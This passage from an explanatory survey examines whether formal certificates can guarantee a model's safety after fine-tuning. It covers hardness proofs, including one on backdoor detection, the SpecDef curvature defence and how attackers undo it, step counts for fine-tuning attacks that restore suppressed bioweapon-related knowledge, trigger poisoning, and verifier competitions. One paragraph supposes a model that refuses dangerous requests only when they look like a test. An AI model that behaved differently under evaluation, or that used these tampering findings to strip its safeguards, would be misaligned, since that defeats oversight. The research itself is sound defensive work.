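The theorem limits methods that are both sound and complete, so interval bounds can still produce valid certificates. Wurm also mentions branch and bound, which splits the box into smaller boxes, and semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the polynomial problem with an easier one that gives a safe bound.

It is also a worst-case result, and the networks people actually train may be easier to verify than the ones in the proof. Random variation in the weights is probably not enough to make them easy to verify, though. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Soltanalian on ReLU networks whose weights are changed slightly at random before verification. Under a standard assumption, no exact method for checking a range of inputs runs in polynomial time on average for these networks.

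The construction needs the weight q on two edges, and the complexity is unknown if each weight appears on only one. This gap matters less for large models because image classifiers reuse weights across the picture and language models apply the same weights to every token. If the region is a flat-sided solid instead of a box, its constraints can set two weights equal, and the theorem holds without reuse. Wurm also leaves open the case where only one weight is uncertain.

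Real devices store weights with limited precision. Wurm notes that restricting the weights to a finite grid moves the related problem of repairing a faulty network into an easier class. By the same reasoning, his original question moves into NP when weights are rounded, because one can write down a harmful setting of the weights and check it. Rounding removes the difficulty with irrational numbers, but exact verification remains impractical for large networks.

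Wurm's paper is a single-author preprint. He says that a language model helped draft some of the paper's arguments and that he checked every proof. The main construction is short enough to check by hand.

The preprint also covers inspecting a finished model for backdoors, a possible substitute for poisoning certificates. The problem is to decide exactly whether some trigger, placed over a fixed part of the input, forces a chosen label whatever the rest of the input contains. For ReLU networks and triggers made from a finite set of values, Wurm proves that this is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems by difficulty, than verifying robustness to changed inputs. Unless a widely held assumption about these levels is false, no complete backdoor detector can rely on only a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier.

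### How curvature controls the speed of training

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a developer can slow harmful fine-tuning before releasing a model's weights. A proof that such fine-tuning takes at least 10,000 steps, for example, would show that every shorter run is safe, without bounding the weights it could reach.

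They start from the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. For example, the loss ½(Lu² + v²) has two weights and is lowest when both are zero. Each gradient step with learning rate α multiplies u by 1 − αL and v by 1 − α. If α is above 2/L, u grows at every step and training diverges, so when L is large, the steep direction u forces a small learning rate and progress along the shallow direction v is slow. If α is 1/L, u reaches zero in one step, but v loses only a fraction 1/L of its value per step. Reducing v to a hundredth of its starting value then takes about 460 steps when L is 100 and about 46,000 when L is 10,000.

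For convex losses, the best general method that uses only gradients brings the loss within ε of its minimum after about

√(2L × d² / ε) steps,

where L is the largest curvature and d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. A hundred times the curvature means ten times as many steps. Strictly speaking, the formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, so a larger value allows training to be slow but doesn't prove that any particular run will be.

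A developer could try to increase either d or L. Rosati and colleagues consider d hard to increase, because a pretrained model's weights are already close to good settings for most new tasks. They therefore increase L without changing the model's outputs.

The two-weight network from earlier, with output w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x), shows how this is possible. Changing w₁ from 2 to 2,000 and w₂ from 3 to 0.003 leaves every output the same. But with a squared-error loss at x = 1, the curvature along w₂ is w₁², which rises from 4 to 4 million. Ordinary gradient descent then diverges unless the learning rate is below about 0.0000005.

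Their method, SpecDef, does something similar to a few layers of a full-sized model. It scales up the largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) of some weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. They prove that the loss's largest curvature is at least the largest singular value of a weight matrix times a factor that depends on the surrounding layers. As long as that factor isn't zero, the developer can raise the curvature without limit.

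In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, every attempt to retrain the model on removed biology knowledge diverged when a multiplier of 10,000 was applied to five layers. This happened at all five learning rates, usually within about ten steps. Scores on ordinary benchmarks moved by at most one percentage point, even with much larger multipliers. In these tests, the defence works by breaking the model during training, which the researchers count as success. It also breaks harmless fine-tuning, so customers couldn't adapt the model. Small multipliers can backfire, because larger gradients sometimes speed up training that hasn't yet diverged.

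### What a knowledgeable attacker can undo

The same paper proves a limit on this kind of defence. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended model. An attacker who understands the defence can reduce M to its k-th root by using a model about k times as large. If M is a million, a model about three times as large reduces it to 100, and one about six times as large reduces it to 10. For a given target value, each tenfold increase in M adds only a fixed amount to the model size the attacker needs, so even a huge multiplier gives the developer little protection.

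Rosati and colleagues tested this on a language model with 360 million weights. Undoing a multiplier of a million took about six times as many weights as the defended model had, and undoing a multiplier of ten million took about ten times as many. SpecDef had already made the defended model more than twice as large as the original. In the second case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

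A companion theorem shows that, if inputs are bounded and the nonlinear functions are well-behaved, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while preserving the outputs. Together, the two theorems rule out curvature control as protection against skilled attackers with enough computing power. Rosati and colleagues still see a use for it in preventing accidents, such as a customer unintentionally removing a model's safety training.

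The theorem shows only that an attacker can remove the slowness caused by artificially high curvature. A model that never learned a subject may still need many steps to learn it, and the theorem puts no limit on how many.

### How many steps undo current safeguards

Rosati and colleagues also measured how long earlier defences last. They used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that serves as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Most of the defences had been applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to suppress this knowledge. ELM trains the model to respond as if it lacked this knowledge. RMU and RepNoise disrupt the model's internal representation of it, and TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. The table gives the average number of steps until accuracy passed 60 percent, at three learning rates.

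| Defence | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | not within 510 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not within 510 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not within 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | not reported | not within 510 | 126 |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ELM delayed the attack by only three steps compared with the undefended model, and TAR delayed it by 46. The first column shows that testing at a low learning rate can make a defence look stronger than it is. At 10⁻⁶, TAR's accuracy was still only 31 percent after 510 steps, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but at 10⁻⁵ the defence failed after 66 steps.

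*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with a search over 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. It scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that comply and are specific and convincing. An attack counts only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because a broken model might comply with every request but be of little use.

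Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, including five variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. One of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but before any attack the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on general knowledge, against about 45 percent for the ordinary model. Another, CRL, trains the model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless requests apart. It reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference to the average under malicious attacks. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

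Some defences did better when the attack was weaker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps and made only 2 percent of its data harmful, then tuned two defences against it. One defence, Booster, reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or above for both defences on every model. Booster may therefore help when a customer's dataset contains a few harmful examples, but its results vary too much between models to rely on. All of these defences try to make a model refuse, and the benchmark's experiments didn't cover models that lack the dangerous knowledge.

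### Filtering the pretraining data

The defence that withstood the most fine-tuning steps in the table of step counts removes a subject from the data before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents containing terms related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents and 9 percent of those in a later training stage. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

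Rosati and colleagues took a filtered model past 60 percent in 126 steps at their highest learning rate. The two teams ran different attacks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they show how much measured resistance depends on the attacker's choices. The comparison with Llama also isn't entirely fair to the other defences, because the filtered model has a different architecture and even its unfiltered counterpart had reached only about 50 percent on this test by the end of pretraining. Some of the delay may come from a weaker model learning more slowly.

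A filtered model can also still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack combining fine-tuning with supplied documents. Even so, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far, but describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

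*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) strengthened filtering by also training the model against the unwanted subject. The researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They then trained each model on medical text, at the learning rate that worked best for the attacker, and counted how many tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model.

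| Weights | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because most defences have failed on large models as well as small ones. General text prediction declined only slightly, though the largest model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone. However, 2.09 million tokens is still very little text, about a hundredth of a percent of the largest model's pretraining data.

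None of these measurements proves that a faster attack doesn't exist. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) shows that removing information from a model cannot provide such a proof by itself. It describes a model whose last layer ignores its input and always gives the same output. That output contains no information about the right answers, but the earlier layers may still compute everything needed to find them. In one version, a single gradient step restores the missing ability.

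They also revisited the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Different weights can compute the same function, as in the two-weight example, but gradient descent may learn at a different speed from each set. When they rewrote the filtered model's weights in this way, it fitted its training questions about as well as the original unfiltered model did in the same number of updates. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights could make it learn more slowly than the filtered one. The experiment used three random seeds and only 293 updates. On questions held out from training, the rewritten filtered model still scored six percentage points lower than the original unfiltered one, a gap similar to the variation between runs. The result casts doubt on how much of the measured resistance comes from missing knowledge, but it doesn't show that filtering has no effect.

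Rosati and colleagues conclude that a certificate has to constrain both what the released model contains and how an attack changes the weights. A certified radius also depends on which of several equivalent sets of weights the network uses. In the two-weight network with weights 2 and 3, w₂ can fall by 0.5 before the output drops to 5. With weights 2,000 and 0.003, which give the same outputs, w₂ can fall by only 0.0005.

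## Whether the certificates can cover limited fine-tuning of large models

"Limited" fine-tuning can mean three things. The final weights may have to be within a fixed distance of the checkpoint. The dataset may be honest except for a fixed number of hostile examples. Or the user may train on any data, but only for a fixed number of steps.

The realistic limit depends on who does the training. A company that fine-tunes its own model on documents from the web mostly has to worry about a few hostile examples. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service must allow for all of a customer's data being hostile, but it controls the number of steps and the learning rate. A publisher who releases the weights can't control either of these settings.

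### From steps to distance

A limit on steps implies a limit on distance, whatever the data. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate α times the average gradient. If training clips every gradient to a length of at most C, then after T steps

distance from the checkpoint ≤ T × α × C.

With α = 0.001 and C = 1, for example, 800 steps cannot move the weights further than 0.8. At that radius, Bansal and colleagues certified a trigger accuracy of 93 percent for their watermarked CIFAR-10 classifier. A company hosting that classifier could let anyone fine-tune it for 800 such steps on any data, and the certificate would still hold, though it would cover the median trigger accuracy of the noisy copies and not the accuracy of the fine-tuned model itself. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, raises the limit on how far the weights can move, making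 it ten times larger if 90 percent carries over.

Developers usually fine-tune language models with a different algorithm, introduced by Kingma and Ba (2014) in *Adam*. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

α × (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient).

Multiplying all the gradients by a thousand doesn't change the step size, because the factor cancels. The step size is therefore limited even without clipping. Kingma and Ba give the limit as approximately α, or 3.16α at their default settings for a gradient that was zero at every earlier step.

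A sound certificate must allow for steps longer than α. If a gradient grows by 11 percent at every step, the running average of its squares lags behind because it gives more weight to old values, and the step approaches 7.27α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no sequence of gradients can produce a longer step at these settings. If the squares are averaged over fewer recent steps, as is common in training language models (β₂ = 0.95 instead of 0.999), the limit is about 1.17α. A company that runs the training can also shorten any longer step to α.

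Poisoning certificates can improve on the distance limit only when much of the data is clean. In Abstract Gradient Training, an adversary who can replace the whole batch can push the average gradient anywhere in the clipping range from −κ to κ, so each step widens the box of possible weights by ακ on either side. After T steps, the certificate guarantees only that every weight is within Tακ of its starting value, which is the same kind of distance limit as before. Voting fails once an adversary controls about half of the shards, which is enough to decide the outcome.

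### What a thousand steps allow

As a rough illustration with assumed values, if each Adam step changes a weight by at most the learning rate, a thousand steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can move every weight by up to 0.01. In a layer with 4,096 inputs per neuron, a typical weight might be about 0.02, so the change could be as large as half the weight.

Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much less, because successive steps partly cancel. If the steps went up and down at random, a thousand of them would move a weight by about √1,000 ≈ 32 times the learning rate, or 0.0003. But someone who chooses the data may be able to push the weights in the same direction at every step, and a guarantee for all data has to allow for that.

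In a neuron with 4,096 inputs of typical size 1 and weights of typical size 0.02, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the weighted sum has a typical size of √4,096 × 0.02 ≈ 1.3. The inputs have an average absolute value of about 0.8, so if every weight moves by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by 4,096 × 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 33, about 25 times its original typical size.

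This figure comes from a tight bound. Each weight enters the sum only once, so the box contains a network with this output. About 40 steps in the same direction would change the sum by its own typical size.

Later layers loosen the bound further. Weights with a typical size of 0.02 have an average absolute value of about 0.016, so the absolute values of the 4,096 weights entering a neuron add up to 4,096 × 0.016 ≈ 65. Interval bound propagation therefore multiplies the error bound by about 65 at every layer, even if the later weights don't change. Keeping the bound within ±1 after ten such layers would limit changes to the first layer's weights to about 10⁻²⁰. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so in practice this box would contain only the checkpoint. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expected early layers to become effectively frozen for this reason.

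This calculation ignores the normalization that real language models apply between layers. Rescaling 4,096 values to a typical size of 1 stops the growth, because none of them can then exceed √4,096 = 64. However, a range of −64 to 64 is almost useless for a number whose typical size is 1.

### A ceiling on every certified radius

No sound method can certify a region that contains a model which breaks the specification. Any successful attack therefore sets an upper limit on the certified radius. Running the attack also takes much less work than building the verifier, so it makes sense to try the attack first.

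The step counts that Rosati and colleagues measured show how small a box can be and still be impossible to certify. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, fine-tuning undid ELM in 23 steps and TAR in 66. If those steps used Adam and none moved a weight by more than the learning rate α, no weight moved by more than 0.00023 in the first model or 0.00066 in the second. A box that lets every weight move that far cannot be certified for the specification "scores at most 60 percent on the biology test". The box for a thousand steps lets each weight move by 0.01, which is 15 times the larger of these limits. The model with filtered pretraining data lasted 126 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵, so its limit is about 0.004, still less than half of 0.01.

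A differently shaped region sometimes avoids this problem. In the watermark experiments, a ball around the checkpoint contained ruined networks that ordinary fine-tuning never came near. A region stretched along the directions of ordinary fine-tuning might have excluded them. But if the user may train on any data, the attack is one of the permitted runs, and every valid region must include the weights it produces. The claim that a thousand steps on any data leave the TAR model safe is then false, so better verification cannot prove it. The company would have to build a more resistant model or restrict the training, for example by projecting the weights onto a certified box.

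The same reasoning applies to poisoning budgets. Souly and colleagues used 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages in response to a trigger, so a certificate for that training procedure could not rule out the behaviour at a budget of 90 examples.

### The largest networks verified by 2026

Where the known attacks fail, the true radius may be large, but proving that it is requires a verifier that can handle the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition that provides the best public comparison of verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds like those of Weng and colleagues, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. The table shows its results on some of the tests. "Refuted" means that it found an input that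 breaks the specification.

| Network | Weights | Numbers in the input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 proved |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that checks the image | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 proved and 12 refuted of 21 |
| Tiny ImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 proved and 38 refuted of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 proved of 200 |
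| Classifiers for sentence embeddings | 4,000 | 30 | 418 proved and 662 refuted of 1,080 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its tests changed only a single pixel. The difficulty of certifying a network depends on its number of weights, its type, and how much can vary.

The transformers matter most here because large language models are also transformers. The two in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads each (attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input). They also use a simpler kind of normalization than usual, chosen to make them easier to verify. Even though no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of its range, the winner left 77 of the 200 cases undecided within the limit of 100 seconds per case. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100,000 times as many weights as the larger of these two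 networks.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases. That result is hard to assess because the proposers had removed nearly all the images for which an attack worked. A tool that answered "proved" every time, whatever the case, would have matched it. The organizers counted ten of ACT's answers on other tests as incorrect. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. A proof about a language model would depend on the quality of similar software.

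The tests that Ladner and colleagues describe all fix the weights and vary only the input. NNV, one of the tools in the competition, recently added support for weight changes, but the competition didn't test that feature. Letting the weights vary makes exact verification harder in the worst case, by Wurm's theorem.

Work on language models is at an earlier stage. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to GPT-2, a model from 2019. They write that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they checked one layer at a time. For each layer, they bounded how much it could differ, over a set of possible internal values, from a simpler network that researchers use to interpret it.

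Ladner and Althoff also propose a way to verify a whole language model. A program would choose a box of possible input values for each block of layers, then prove that the block maps every input in its box to an output inside the next block's box. The error cannot build up from block to block, because each proof starts from a box of known size. For GPT-2 the boxes don't yet fit together, and the one at layer 6 is about five times too small. They believe that more computation, larger boxes and retraining some of the blocks could close the gap.

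The same plan could in principle cover fine-tuning if each block had a box of weights as well as a box of inputs. But each block's outputs would have to stay inside the next block's input box for every permitted weight change. In the example with 4,096 inputs per neuron, a weight change of 0.01 moves the output by 25 times its usual size.

### Making large models easier to certify

One option is to freeze the original model and certify only a small adapter. This leaves far fewer uncertain weights, but their effect still passes through all the frozen layers that follow.

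Measuring changes by their overall length gives tighter bounds than tracking an interval for each value. Suppose an adapter's change to a matrix has a norm of at most 0.01. An input of 4,096 values with a typical size of 1 has a length of about 64, so the output moves by a length of at most about 0.64. A random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with weights of typical size 0.02 stretches a vector by a factor of at most about 2.6, whereas intervals grow by a factor of 65. Over nine layers, the growth is about 5,000 instead of 10¹⁶. That is still too large for a useful certificate, and trained matrices often stretch some directions more than random ones do. Attention's sensitivity is also harder to bound because it multiplies input-dependent values together.

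Putting adapters only in the last layers avoids most of this growth but improves performance less. In Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling experiment, adapting only the last three layers gave about half the improvement of adapting every layer.

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of depth, but its certified radius doesn't grow with the number of weights, while the distance that fine-tuning covers does. Suppose a model tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, as large as a typical weight. With 10,000 noisy copies, the certified radius can't exceed about 0.074. A single Adam step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can move 7 billion weights by a total distance of 0.84, so the first step could already exceed the radius. With the same noise, fine-tuning an adapter of 4 million weights could exceed it in four steps.

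Voting also works at any depth, but it is costly to run and offers nothing to a company whose customers supply all the data.

The remaining option is to train the model so that it is easier to certify. For changes to pixels, this has produced good results on small classifiers, but the classifiers lose accuracy. The competition included image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen, one of its organizers, had trained with recent methods of this kind. The table shows his results for the standard-width version of each network. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no allowed pixel change alters the answer.

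| Images | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers label well over 90 percent of images correctly. Even for these specially trained networks and their wider versions, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, with a limit of about 17 minutes per image.

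On GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff included the verifier's bound when training the simpler network for layer 6. This cut the proven limit on its error by about 90 percent, and low-rank adapters also reduced the error. But they retrained only the simpler network, not GPT-2 itself.

The interval arithmetic suggests that doing the same for a whole language model would be hard. To stop the error from growing at each layer, the absolute weights entering a neuron would have to add up to about 1 instead of 65. Each neuron could then depend strongly on only a few of its 4,096 inputs. A model might still work well under that restriction, but testing this would require training one with the restriction from the start.

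### What the specification leaves out

Even a tight proof guarantees only the property that was specified. The certificates described so far concern accuracy on labelled examples, fixed predictions, safe actions in a small grid world and named harmful outputs, but not the model's goals. Two models can give the same answers on a test even if one refuses dangerous requests because of its safety training and the other refuses them only when they look like a test.

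A certificate over a finite list of prompts also does not cover the model's behaviour on any other prompt. A hostile customer could fine-tune a model to respond badly to one unusual phrase without changing its answers to the listed prompts. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover all permitted weights and all possible prompts at once, and there are far too many prompts to check one by one.

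A program can cover many prompts at once by bounding the model's output over a continuous set of embeddings, but the original model may already violate the specification. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21 percent of cases, so a specification requiring the prediction to stay the same under rewording would fail before any fine-tuning.

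A developer could instead use a second network to score the generated answers for harm. The proof would then be about the score, so a harmful answer that the second network misclassifies as harmless would count as safe. The score also needs a fixed range. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict their guarantees about new data to such scores, because a finite sample can easily miss a rare but enormous value.

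Interpretability research might eventually supply specifications about a model's internal workings. The simpler networks in Ladner and Althoff's experiments are designed to have "features", internal signals that people can label, such as one that is active when a text is about growing a pathogen. A specification could require this feature to respond to all requests about growing a pathogen. In one of their examples, however, slightly rewording a request changed the most active features from ones about pathogen cultures to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on these features would have let the request through.

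After retraining, they could prove only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 under such changes. They think this is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to rewording. They also point out that a simpler network can match the model closely and still have no feature for some unsafe concept. Fine-tuning also changes the layers that the simpler network is meant to match, so the match would have to hold over the whole region of weights.

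### Whether formal guarantees can scale

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), is the best-known case for optimism. It proposes safety guarantees with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check.

Such a proof could cover a plan or computer program that an AI system proposes, rather than the weights of a large network. The AI system would supply a proof that its proposal meets the specification, and a program much simpler than the AI system could check the proof before anyone acts on the proposal. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is very hard, so nobody has to trust the system that found it.

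For fine-tuning, the checker has a large advantage over a certificate that covers any region of weights. It works the same way whatever model it checks, so its guarantee covers every fine-tuned version, including one trained entirely on hostile data. A badly fine-tuned model could propose dangerous plans, but the checker would reject them.

There is also some evidence that AI can reduce the work of building verifiers. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner, and none of its answers counted as incorrect. However, it mostly combines known methods, and it didn't prove anything about networks much larger than those its competitors handled.

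Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as some model of the world is accurate. He argues that for the threats people worry about most, such as engineered pathogens, the biology and human behaviour involved are too complicated to model precisely. He also doubts that advances in AI will solve this problem soon enough to help.

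Supporters can reply that a model of the world can be approximate and include uncertainty, since engineers already certify bridges and aircraft using approximate models with safety margins. This is a good answer for a power grid controller, because engineers can write down the physics and the limits on safe operation. It is a much weaker answer for a general chatbot, because the harm from what the chatbot says depends on who reads it and what they do next.

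Dickson's objection is weaker against a certificate that a model keeps 90 percent accuracy on a particular set of examples, because that claim is about numbers and needs no model of the physical world. The objection does apply to specifications about harm, which most people would want a certificate for a large language model to cover.

A separate checker also protects only those who use it. A company can run one between its hosted model and its customers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out, so the protection for models with published weights has to be in the weights.
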